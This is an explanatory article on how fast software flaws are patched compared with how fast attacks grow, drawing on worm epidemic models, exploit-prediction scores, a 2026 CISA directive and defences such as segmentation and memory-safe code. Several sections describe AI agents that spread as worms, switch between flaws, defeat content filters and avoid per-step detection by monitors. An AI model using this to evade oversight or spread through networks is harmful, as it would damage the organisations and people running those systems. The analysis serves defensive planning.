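In the baseline example, the attack growth rate is 0.15, the discovery rate is 0.25 and the effective patching rate is 0.20, which gives an expected 34 exploits. Cosandal and colleagues then assume that AI doubles the rates of discovery, patching and attacker arrival. Effective patching rises to 1.20 and discovery to 0.50, but attack growth rises to 0.55, so the expected number of exploits becomes infinite.

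The result depends on which rates double. Net attack growth more than tripled because θ, the rate at which attackers finish and leave, stayed the same. If AI also doubled θ, growth would be only 0.30 and the expected number of exploits would fall to about 7. But attackers with AI agents have little reason to leave after one success, so the pessimistic assumption that θ stays the same may be closer to the truth.

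Cosandal and colleagues prove that, for a fixed sum of the discovery and patching rates, the best split sets the discovery rate equal to the effective patching rate. The result assumes that both rates cost the same to raise. A company that depends on outside suppliers for discovery and repair can't divide its money this way.

### A 43-day doubling time

A simpler case makes the threshold easier to see. Suppose attack activity against a flaw starts at 1 and grows at rate g, so that it is e^(gt) after t days. The patching time is random and follows an exponential distribution with rate m. The expected level of activity when the patch arrives is

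∫ m e^(−mt) × e^(gt) dt = m/(m − g),

provided that g is smaller than m. As g approaches m, the result grows without limit.

Verizon's median of 43 days for completed repairs gives m = ln 2/43, or about 0.016 a day. The threshold is then a 43-day doubling time for attack activity.

| Attack activity doubles every | Expected level when the patch arrives |
|---|---|
| 172 days | 1.3 |
| 86 days | 2 |
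| 50 days | 7 |
| 44 days | 44 |
| 43 days or less | infinite |

With a half-life of exactly 43 days, the chance that a flaw is still open halves every 43 days while the activity against it doubles. Each further 43 days therefore adds the same amount to the average, so the average is infinite.

Real patching is slower than this curve, especially on the machines that wait longest. An exponential distribution with a 43-day median would leave 0.3% of flaws open after a year, but Qualys found 9% of instances still open. In the second half of that year, the open share fell with a half-life of about 317 days. If patching continued at that pace, attacks that doubled every ten months would cross the threshold.

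Yun and colleagues found the same problem in open-source repairs. The repair times have a heavy tail, meaning very long delays are much more common than under an exponential distribution. If the tail falls as a power of time, exponential growth at any positive rate eventually overtakes it, so no such rate is safe. However, their data measure how long developers took to fix the code, not how long owners took to install the fix.

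### A limited number of targets

Attacks can't grow exponentially forever, because a limited number of machines have the flaw. Suppose 10,000 machines have it and attackers start with control of one. The number they control doubles at regular intervals until a patch protects every machine at once or attackers control all 10,000.

If the number doubles every 43 days, the expected total when growth stops is about 10, although the formula without a limit gives infinity. The expected total is about 200 at a doubling time of 21.5 days and about 2,700 at seven days. With a limited number of targets, the total does not jump suddenly at the threshold, but it soon rises steeply as growth gets faster.

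Cosandal and colleagues keep the total finite in another way, by assuming that a flaw's appeal fades after the first attacker finds it. Interest can also revive, since VulnCheck found that attackers first exploited some flaws more than four years after publication. A new tool or a published exploit could attract attackers to a flaw they had ignored.

The model also treats repair as one event, although owners have to install a patch after developers write it. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) models the two steps separately. In the data it used, 78% of patches existed before the flaw became public. For the rest, its curve gives a median wait of about ten days after disclosure. Once a patch was available, the share of systems without it halved about every 100 days.

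Halving the time it takes to write late patches would therefore save about five days for roughly a fifth of flaws, while halving the time it takes to install patches would save about 50 days for nearly all of them. Lohn and Jackson conclude that faster installation could matter more than automating the writing of patches or exploits. They note that their 100-day figure for installation may include some time developers spent writing patches, but this would not change the result much.

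### The epidemic equation

A worm needs no new attackers, because each infected machine attacks others. The standard model comes from the study of infectious disease. Let i be the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and β the number of machines that each infected one would infect per unit of time at the start. Then

di/dt = βi(1 − i).

At first almost every vulnerable machine is uninfected, so the number of infections grows exponentially. Growth slows later because the worm increasingly tries machines it has already infected.

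On 19 July 2001, the Code Red worm began spreading through a documented flaw in Microsoft's web server. It infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives Code Red's doubling time as about 37 minutes.

The Slammer worm, released on 25 January 2003, attacked Microsoft's database software. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It infected at least 75,000 machines. Slammer carried no destructive program, but its traffic overloaded networks, and airlines had to cancel flights.

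Slammer spread so fast because it fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes and did not wait for a reply, whereas Code Red had to contact each address and wait for an answer before sending the attack. In the early phase, an infected machine sent about 4,000 packets a second on average. At its initial speed, the worm would have infected 75,000 machines in just over two minutes, but it soon filled the available network capacity and slowed down.

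### Patching before and during an outbreak

Patching can be added to the equation by giving owners a rate p at which they patch machines, including infected ones that they also clean. If s is the share of machines that are vulnerable and uninfected, then

di/dt = βis − pi

ds/dt = −βis − ps.

The number of infected machines grows as long as βs is larger than p. Patching before the outbreak lowers s, and patching during it raises p.

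By July 2002, six months before Slammer appeared, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw that the worm used. If owners had patched 90% of the 75,000 machines that were still vulnerable, the number of infected machines would have doubled every 85 seconds instead of every 8.5. Slammer could still have infected most of the remaining 7,500 machines in about 20 minutes, but the other 67,500 would have been safe.

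Patching was far too slow to stop Slammer during the outbreak. With a median time to patch of 43 days, it would have reduced the worm's growth rate by about one part in 437,000. To stop the growth, owners would have had to clean and patch half of the infected machines every 8.5 seconds. Network operators began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, but by then the worm had reached almost every machine it could infect.

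Code Red spread more slowly, but still far too fast for people to patch machines by hand. Most owners took 16 days to remove the flaw, and thousands of machines were still unpatched after six weeks. Owners were slow to patch again in 2017, when the worms WannaCry and NotPetya spread. Guan and colleagues point out that a patch for the flaw both worms used had been available for months. WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days, and NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage.

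For Slammer, WannaCry and NotPetya, the time that mattered was between the patch and the outbreak. Owners had months to patch, longer than the typical delays in Verizon's data, but enough machines were still unpatched at the slow end of the survival curve to cause a disaster.

Newer epidemic models differ in how they treat repair during an outbreak. *Effective Delayed Patching for Transient Malware Control on Networks* (2025) assumes that an infected machine stays infected at first, because people may need days or weeks to identify the exploit and develop a cure. It works out which machines to patch when the budget is limited. *Internet malware propagation* (2026) adds groups for recovered and vaccinated machines and calculates a threshold for the spread. This approach is more useful for malware slow enough for people to respond to.

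### Containing Code Red

If patching takes days, networks can still try to block a worm's traffic. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and each infected machine trying to infect others ten times a second. They counted a defence as fully effective if it kept infections to 1% of the vulnerable machines after 24 hours. To allow for worms that spread unusually fast early on by chance, they used the 95th percentile of at least 100 simulations.

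Blocking the addresses of infected machines worked only if everyone reacted to each infection within 20 minutes. An infected machine tries random addresses from about 4.3 billion. At 10 tries per second, with 360,000 vulnerable machines, it takes an average of 4.3 billion / (10 × 360,000) ≈ 1,190 seconds, or about 20 minutes, to find one. If the network blocks infected machines before then, each infects fewer than one other on average and the outbreak dies out.

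Filtering traffic by its content gave defenders up to two hours to respond. Once they know what a worm's attack looks like, they can block it from every infected machine at once, including those they have not yet discovered. Defenders have less time against faster worms. Against a worm making 1,000 infection attempts a second, filtering had to begin within about two minutes, and Slammer averaged four times that rate.

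These results assume that every network takes part. When Moore and colleagues modelled filters for the customers of 75% of the internet's networks, the worm still reached more than a quarter of vulnerable machines. Filters at the 40 best-connected internet providers kept infections below 5%, because most traffic passes through those providers.

Filters at the top 100 providers covered 99.7% of the paths between networks, but a faster worm, making 100 attempts a second, spread through the remaining paths. It infected at least 18% of vulnerable machines, however quickly the filters reacted.

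### An attacker that changes flaws

An AI agent can move to another flaw when owners close one, so they remain exposed until they close the last one it can use. Suppose a company has 20 such flaws, and each has an independent patching time with a median of 43 days. The median time to close all 20 is about 210 days. If attack activity doubles every 86 days, its expected level when the company closes the last flaw is about 8 times its starting level, compared with 2 times if there were only one flaw.

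New flaws may prevent the company from ever reaching that point. If patching times are exponentially distributed with a median of 43 days, their mean is 62 days. If two more usable flaws appear each month, about four are open on average, and the company is free of them less than 2% of the time. An agent can therefore nearly always find a way in, even though the repair queue is stable.

In the epidemic equation, the agent's ability to switch between flaws raises s. With 20 flaws, each unpatched on 5% of machines independently of the others, an agent can enter 64% of machines. Patching one flaw on every machine would lower that only to 62%, though it would stop a worm that relied on that flaw alone.

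This flexibility makes the agent slower. In 15 runs on a network of 33 machines, the worm built by Guan and colleagues copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines in seven days and took about five days to reach half the network. It had to make hundreds of requests to its language model for each target. Only 44% of its attempts to exploit a flaw succeeded, though other copies could try the same machine again.

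Its growth was roughly linear at first, whereas the epidemic equation predicts exponential growth. One likely reason is that only machines with a suitable graphics processor could run the language model. Infecting other machines did not add computing power, because they depended on the machines running the model for their decisions.

This worm infected about three new machines a day, so a company could reduce the number of infected machines by cleaning and fully repairing more than three a day. Slammer spread too fast for that kind of response. But faster models would leave defenders less time, and the network was small and undefended. Every machine had at least one exploitable flaw, could reach every other machine, and ran no antivirus software.

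An agent that writes a different attack for each machine also makes content filtering less useful. Moore and colleagues warned in 2003 that a worm which kept changing its form could need a separate filter for every infected machine. Filtering would then work no better than blocking addresses, and defenders' time to respond to a worm like Code Red would drop from two hours to 20 minutes. Defenders would have much longer against a worm as slow as the one in the laboratory.

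If the agent can find unknown flaws, it also races the defender to find them. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) assumes that both searches take a random amount of time and treats repair after a compromise as a separate step. Suppose the attacker would take 12 months on average to find a particular flaw and the defender would take four. The attacker then has a 25% chance of finding it first. If repair after the break-in takes 60 days, the expected length of the compromise is 15 days. Doubling the speed of both searches doesn't change this, but halving the repair time cuts it to 7.5 days.

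### The rates still missing

Repair capacity is the easiest rate to measure. In *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing*, Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal (2026) estimate the number of active staff and their output using only the dates on which flaws were found and fixed. They report 91% to 96% accuracy on open-source records and a logistics company's security tickets. An organisation could use such an estimate to calculate how many more reports it can handle before its backlog grows.

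None of these models uses a measured growth rate for attacks on individual flaws, although the 43-day threshold depends on that rate. Cosandal and colleagues chose their rates to illustrate the mathematics. They cite a 2026 campaign in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents against PaperCut, a print-management program, and compromised at least 440 exposed installations. A final count doesn't show how quickly the number grew or whether the growth stopped because of patching, a lack of targets or a loss of interest.

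The effect of a backlog on the spread of an intrusion is also unknown. Most organisations can't observe it directly, so Faghani varied it over a 40-fold range and found that the results were sensitive to it in the lower part of that range. He suggests estimating it by comparing companies' backlogs with their records of incidents and near misses.

To model attacks by AI agents, researchers would need to know how often several patches are missing from the same machine, how long an agent takes to enter each machine, and how much defenders slow it down. Scanner records that Qualys and others already hold could show how often missing patches overlap. Measuring the other two requires larger test networks with active defenders.

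Decoy machines could provide a first estimate of attack growth if their operators published daily counts of attempts to exploit each flaw, starting on the day of disclosure. The operators would also have to count attackers, because a hundred addresses may belong to a hundred criminals or to one agent that has hijacked a hundred machines, and only the second case is evidence that the attack is spreading by itself.

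## Defences for networks that cannot patch in time

Owners who can't install every patch in time can choose which to install first, let suppliers install them automatically, or limit how far an intruder can get by using the flaws that remain. Suppliers can also ship software with fewer flaws. Most of the evidence for these defences concerns human attackers and ordinary worms, and much less of it concerns AI agents.

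### Choosing 150 flaws out of 1,000

Companies have long ranked flaws by severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. The score reflects how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much damage that would do, but not how likely attackers are to exploit it. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Its inputs include the vendor, the flaw's age, online mentions and published exploit code, according to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025). EPSS scores change daily and do not account for how a particular company has set up its network.

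Suppose a company has 1,000 open flaws and can repair 150 this month, and attackers will try to exploit 20 of the 1,000. If the company picks the 150 at random, it will repair three of those 20 on average.

EPSS should do much better. *Introducing EPSS v4*, published by Empirical Security, which maintains the system, compares EPSS with a rule of repairing every flaw with a severity of 7 or more. That rule selected 50.7% of all published flaws and caught 74.6% of those that attackers used in the following 30 days. EPSS caught about the same share by selecting only 6% of published flaws. At that rate, the company's 150 repairs would include at least 15 of the 20.

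However, that test probably overstates how well EPSS performs, because attackers exploit many of the same flaws from one month to the next, and recorded exploitation is one of the model's inputs. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, ran a harder test. They took the scores of newly published flaws 30 days after publication, removed the flaws already in CISA's KEV catalogue, and checked which of the rest CISA added in the next 180 days. The table shows how many of those additions each method caught.

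| Share of flaws selected | EPSS, 2025 (of 40) | CVSS, 2025 (of 40) | EPSS, early 2026 (of 11) | CVSS, early 2026 (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 5% | 16 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 10% | 20 | 9 | 3 | 5 |

A random 10% would have included about four of the 40 and one of the 11. If the company's repairs were only as well chosen as the 10% selections by EPSS, they would fix about 10 of the 20 flaws at the 2025 rate, or five or six at the early 2026 rate.

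Severity scores are too coarse to rank flaws well. In the 2025 data, 3,743 flaws shared a score of 9.8, but the 5% selection had only 1,678 places for them, so publication order determined which ones were included. Even the best possible choice among them would have caught only nine of the 40.

CISA added 92 of the 2025 flaws to its KEV catalogue before the 30 days were up, 70 of them within a week of publication, and another 40 later. A team that reviews its rankings once a month will be late for most of these flaws, however good the predictions are. Anthropic advises patching everything in the KEV catalogue first and then everything above a chosen EPSS score, and Empirical Security's *Anthropic Is Right About EPSS. That Still Leaves the Hard Part* quotes this advice with approval.

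The choice of EPSS threshold matters a great deal. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, report Koscinski and colleagues' finding that only 19.9% of flaws that attackers later exploited had ever scored above 0.5. But 0.5 is a very high threshold. One flaw in Martinuz and Ceravolo's data scored 0.035 a week after publication, which already put it in the top 5%. By day 30 its score had risen to 0.638, and CISA listed it about seven weeks later.

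A factory that can patch only once a year also needs a longer forecast than 30 days. Hellsten and colleagues convert the monthly probability p into a yearly one, assuming it stays constant:

1 − (1 − p)^(365/30).

A flaw with a 5% chance of exploitation each month has a 46% chance over a year. EPSS tends to give flaws in industrial equipment very low scores because criminals find it hard to make money from attacking a power substation, but a government that wants to cut off the electricity doesn't need to make money from the attack.

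### CISA's change of June 2026

Before June 2026, CISA's rules for civilian federal agencies set patching deadlines mainly by a flaw's severity and whether it was in the KEV catalogue. Agencies had 15 days to repair a critical flaw on an internet-facing system and 30 days for a high-severity one. Each KEV entry also had its own due date, usually two or three weeks away. Agencies had to report their progress in fixing the catalogued flaws, but the rule did not penalise those that missed a deadline, according to SecurityWeek.

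CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) replaced these rules on 10 June with four yes-or-no questions. Is the machine reachable from the public internet? Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue? Can an attacker automate every step of exploiting it? Does exploiting it give the attacker total rather than partial control? CISA publishes the answers to the last three for every CVE entry, so an agency only has to answer the first itself.

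CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out all 16 combinations of answers, which reduce to the following.

| Questions answered "yes" | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Three or four | 3 days |
| Two | 14 days, or 60 if they are automation and total control |
| Only the KEV catalogue | 14 days |
| Only internet exposure, or only automation | 60 days |
| Only total control, or none | Next major upgrade |

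If a flaw with a three-day deadline is in the catalogue and gives total control, the agency must also check whether somebody has already broken in. Restarting a machine to finish installing a patch erases its memory, which may hold the only traces of an intruder. Under the guidance, agencies should therefore collect that evidence within the first day and then patch, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

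An agency can also extend some patching deadlines by taking a server off the internet. If the server has a flaw that allows automated total control but is not in the KEV catalogue, disconnecting it extends the deadline from 3 days to 60. If the flaw is in the catalogue, the deadline stays at 3 days because three of the answers are still "yes".

CISA's new rule requires less work overall. CISA found that only 1% of agencies' flaws needed repair within three days and more than 60% could wait for the next system update, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said CISA chose three days rather than 24 hours because agencies could meet that deadline. CISA also gave them 180 days, until 7 December, to put some of the new procedures in place, so it is too early to know whether he was right.

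### If attackers stop choosing the usual flaws

EPSS is trained on past attacks. Until recently, writing a new exploit took rare skill, so most attackers had good reason to reuse published exploits for popular products. An agent that can write an exploit with little effort could instead start with whatever flaws its target has.

Suppose that agents that ignore the usual patterns choose half of the 20 attacked flaws in the earlier example. At Empirical Security's rate, the 150 repairs would cover 75% of the flaws that ordinary attackers choose but only 15% of those that the agents choose, which is no better than chance. The number of attacked flaws repaired would fall from 15 to nine.

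There is little evidence so far that this has happened. The share of published flaws that attackers use has stayed near 1.4% through 2026, though it could have done so even if attackers now pick different flaws. EPSS's success rate in the 5% selections fell from 16 of 40 in 2025 to 3 of 11 in early 2026, but if its true rate were still 40%, it would catch three or fewer of 11 about 30% of the time by chance.

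Mayoral-Vilches claims that EPSS already fails because, among exploited flaws, those with the highest scores were exploited later, and nearly half of the flaws exploited fastest had low scores. But his data include only exploited flaws, so they cannot be used to test EPSS's main purpose, which is to separate these from the far larger number that are never exploited. The data do suggest that a low score in the first few days gives little reassurance.

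*FORGE* (2026), which describes a group of AI agents that try to exploit published flaws, criticises EPSS for using the existence of exploit code as a major input without checking that the code works. Agents could test exploit code on a large scale, and defenders would then know which flaws an agent can exploit, as well as which ones people have exploited before.

The developers keep retraining the model. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, the version they released in June scored 0.633 on their own test, where a random guess scores about 0.025 and a perfect model scores 1. The version that Martinuz and Ceravolo tested scored 0.514. Retraining can keep up with gradual changes in attackers' habits, but the model can learn a new habit only after some victims have been attacked that way.

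CISA's questions depend less on past exploitation, since a flaw that nobody has ever exploited still gets a three-day deadline if the other three answers are "yes". But the answer on automation may change. Some flaws count as hard to automate because an attacker has to adapt the exploit to each target, which AI agents do well. If CISA reclassified many such flaws, far more than 1% would need repair within three days. The rule also lets agencies leave many internal flaws until the next upgrade, and an AI agent that has got in with a stolen password could use them before then.

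### Automatic updates and the CrowdStrike failure

When suppliers install patches themselves, they remove most of the delay caused by owners, which is why far fewer browsers than routers are left unpatched. But a faulty update can reach every customer before anyone notices.

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's Falcon program crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of the total, by Microsoft's estimate. Falcon watches computers for signs of attack and regularly downloads small files that describe new kinds of suspicious behaviour. One of that day's files caused it to read a 21st value from a list that held only 20. Because Falcon ran inside the core of Windows, reading past the end of the list crashed the whole computer. Hospitals postponed operations and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

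CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but that didn't help machines that had already crashed. Many crashed again on every restart before they could download a fix, so somebody had to delete the file by hand. About 97% of the affected sensors were running again six days later.

The file was not a security patch, and even careful customers could not delay it. They could choose to run an older version of the Falcon program, but CrowdStrike sent these files to everyone at once. It has since begun releasing them in stages and lets customers delay them.

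Releasing an update in stages adds little to the usual delay. If a supplier updates 1% of machines on the first day, another 9% on the second and the rest on the third, the average machine waits less than two days longer than it would without stages. Verizon's median for completed repairs is 43 days. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of its customers and stopped after 78 minutes, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

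Staged rollouts catch crashes much better than subtle faults, since nobody may notice for weeks that a computer is printing slightly wrong invoices. They also let attackers study the patch while 99% of machines are still waiting for it. Skipping the stages may be safer when criminals are already exploiting a flaw widely.

An attacker can also take over the update system. In 2017 the NotPetya worm first spread through hijacked updates of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and customers who updated promptly were the first victims. A digital signature proves that an update came from the supplier's systems, which doesn't help if an attacker controls those systems.

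The need to restart machines is a smaller obstacle to patching, and suppliers can reduce it. Microsoft's hotpatching changes a program in memory while it runs, which cuts the planned restarts of an eligible Windows machine from 12 a year to four. It doesn't cover every kind of update, and the old devices that go unpatched longest seldom support anything like it.

### Limiting what an intruder can reach

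An owner can reduce the danger of a missing patch by making the flawed machine harder to reach. The logistics company could put its 300 printers on a separate part of the network (a segment) that accepts connections only from the server that sends them labels. An attacker on an office computer would then have to take over that server before attacking the last unpatched printer. The company could also give the server an account that can print but can't change settings, so that an attacker who takes over the server gains less.

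NotPetya is the best-known example of what happens without such limits. The worm copied passwords from the memory of each machine it entered and used them to log in to others, including fully patched ones. At the shipping company Maersk, it spread through much of the network within hours. Maersk later said it had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. It could do this partly because one copy of the directory that controls all its accounts survived in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the machine offline before the worm arrived.

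Maersk's luck also shows why companies should keep some backups disconnected. An agent could find and delete connected backups before attacking, or wait until every recent copy contained its back door.

AISI's Zero Energy network is the strongest test of a well-designed defence against AI agents. The two models that took control of it needed a median of 15 hours or more, with no security team watching. AISI did not also test the network without its internal barriers, so it is unclear how much of that time the barriers were responsible for.

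A monitoring team might detect the attacker during those hours. An attacker needs 32 steps to take over AISI's earlier network. If defenders had an independent 5% chance of noticing each step, the attacker would complete all 32 unseen only 19% of the time. At 10% per step, this would drop to 3%. Defenders also have to react before the attacker finishes. The fastest run on Zero Energy took just over five hours, so an attack that fast could start after the staff went home and finish before they returned.

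In practice, the chances of detection at each step are not independent either. An agent that logs in with an administrator's password may look normal at every step. It could also attack a hundred companies, accepting that most will catch it.

AI agents can monitor and defend a network overnight. Mayoral-Vilches, whose company sells such agents, cites *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, a 2026 study by his own group in which AI defenders reduced attackers' success rate to between 0% and 55%. This wide range suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the network or the models involved. Even so, the study is one of the few that test AI attackers against active defenders.

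Stolen passwords undermine both segmentation and monitoring. Anthropic advises companies to use "hardware-bound" credentials, which are harder to steal, and to switch off systems they no longer need, according to daily.dev's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense*. A hardware-bound key stays inside a chip, so an agent cannot copy it even if it reads every file on the machine. An agent that controls the machine can still use the chip to log in, but only until defenders disconnect the machine.

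A network divided into segments still has to allow some connections between them. The server that distributes patches, for example, usually has to reach every machine, which makes it an excellent target. If it is poorly protected, an attacking agent can use it to get around all the barriers between segments.

### Memory-safe code in Android

In C and C++, a program can write outside the block of memory it has reserved, as the printer's picture library did. Memory-safe languages such as Java, Kotlin and Rust prevent most such errors. If the picture function had been written in ordinary Rust, its multiplication could still have given the wrong size. But the program would have stopped at the first write outside the block, so the attacker could have halted the printer but not taken control of it.

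Google began to favour memory-safe languages for new Android code around 2019 and left most of the old code alone. Memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, 24% in 2024 and less than 20% in 2025. The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the drop in their share over those years was not just the result of other kinds of flaw becoming more common.

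In November 2025, Google reported that it had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's approximately five million lines of Rust and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code.

The comparison favours Rust somewhat, because people have had less time to search its newer code. In the open-source projects that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied, vulnerabilities lasted about four years on average. If the Rust code is two years old on average and its flaws are found at the same pace, people would have found nearly 40% of them by now. The true density would then be two or three times higher, which is a small correction to a gap of several thousand times.

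Rust's protection is weaker in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers switch off some of the checks, usually to communicate with older code or with hardware. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in such blocks. Memory safety also doesn't prevent a forgotten password check or a key left in a public file. An agent that finds fewer memory errors can look for these instead, and many intrusions in 2026 already began with stolen credentials.

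Google could leave its old code in C and C++ partly because its data showed that code becomes safer with age. Five-year-old code had 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. These figures include only the flaws that people had found. AI search is good at finding old flaws that earlier methods missed, so the old code may have been less safe than it appeared.

Most owners get memory safety only when they buy new products. An office will replace its phones within a few years, while a factory may run the same controller until the late 2030s.

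### Less code, and proven code

Suppliers can also remove code that nobody uses. The label printer needs one picture format, but its library might read 20, and a flaw in any of them could let an attacker in. Azad, Laperdrix and Nikiforakis tested this idea in *Less is More* (2019) on four popular web applications. They recorded which parts of each program ran during typical use and deleted the rest. The smaller versions still worked. They had 46% less code and about half the complexity, and they no longer contained the code behind dozens of known vulnerabilities.

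A recording of typical use can miss features the owner needs. If nobody restores a backup during the recording, the restore function may be removed, and the owner will find out only when they need it. Agents can also attack the remaining features, which often handle data from outside.

For a very small program, developers can go further and prove that the code does what its specification requires. Klein and colleagues did this in 2009 for seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C. Their proof was about 200,000 lines long, and a computer checked every step. The proof revealed 144 bugs that testing had missed. The project took about 20 person-years, nearly half of which went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse.

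At the same rate, a proof for the 20.6 million lines in the June 2023 scan of Linux would take about 47,000 person-years. The actual effort would probably be greater, because the parts of a large program interact more. AI could do much of this work. A proof checker automatically rejects wrong proofs, whereas a wrong patch can pass every test. People would still have to decide what the specification should require, because even a correct proof offers no protection if the requirement is wrong.

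The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly language were correct. A later proof covered the compiled program, which removed the need to trust the compiler. The proof does not rule out leaks through timing, and the hardware assumption proved important in 2018, when researchers published Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws that let one program infer another's secrets by timing its own operations.

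seL4 is most useful for containment, because a small proven kernel can separate large unproven programs from each other. DARPA tested this on an unmanned helicopter. Professional attackers received access to one part of the helicopter's computer, which ran ordinary Linux, and tried to reach the flight controls. They could crash their own part but could not break out of it. The same design would stop an AI agent that attacks only the software, as long as the assumptions hold and nobody has given the Linux part permission to send commands to the controls.

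### Automated repair in use

Companies have begun using AI agents to repair real products. In October 2025, Google DeepMind said its agent CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes in six months to open-source projects, one of which had 4.5 million lines of code. DeepMind's researchers reviewed every patch before sending it. By 2026, companies repairing their own code were moving much faster. Anthropic's customers, for example, patched 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

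CodeMender can also protect against flaws that nobody has found yet. Google used it to add instructions for automatic bounds checks to parts of libwebp, an image library. In 2023, attackers had used a buffer overflow in libwebp to break into iPhones. According to Google, the new checks would have made that overflow, and most others in the same parts of the library, impossible to exploit. Fixing a whole class of errors leaves an attacking agent fewer alternatives than blocking a single exploit.

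People still have to judge which findings matter, review the patches, publish a release and agree to a restart.

Developers who run their own web service can automate most of these steps, undo a bad patch within minutes and protect every server the same day, but the label printer has none of these advantages.
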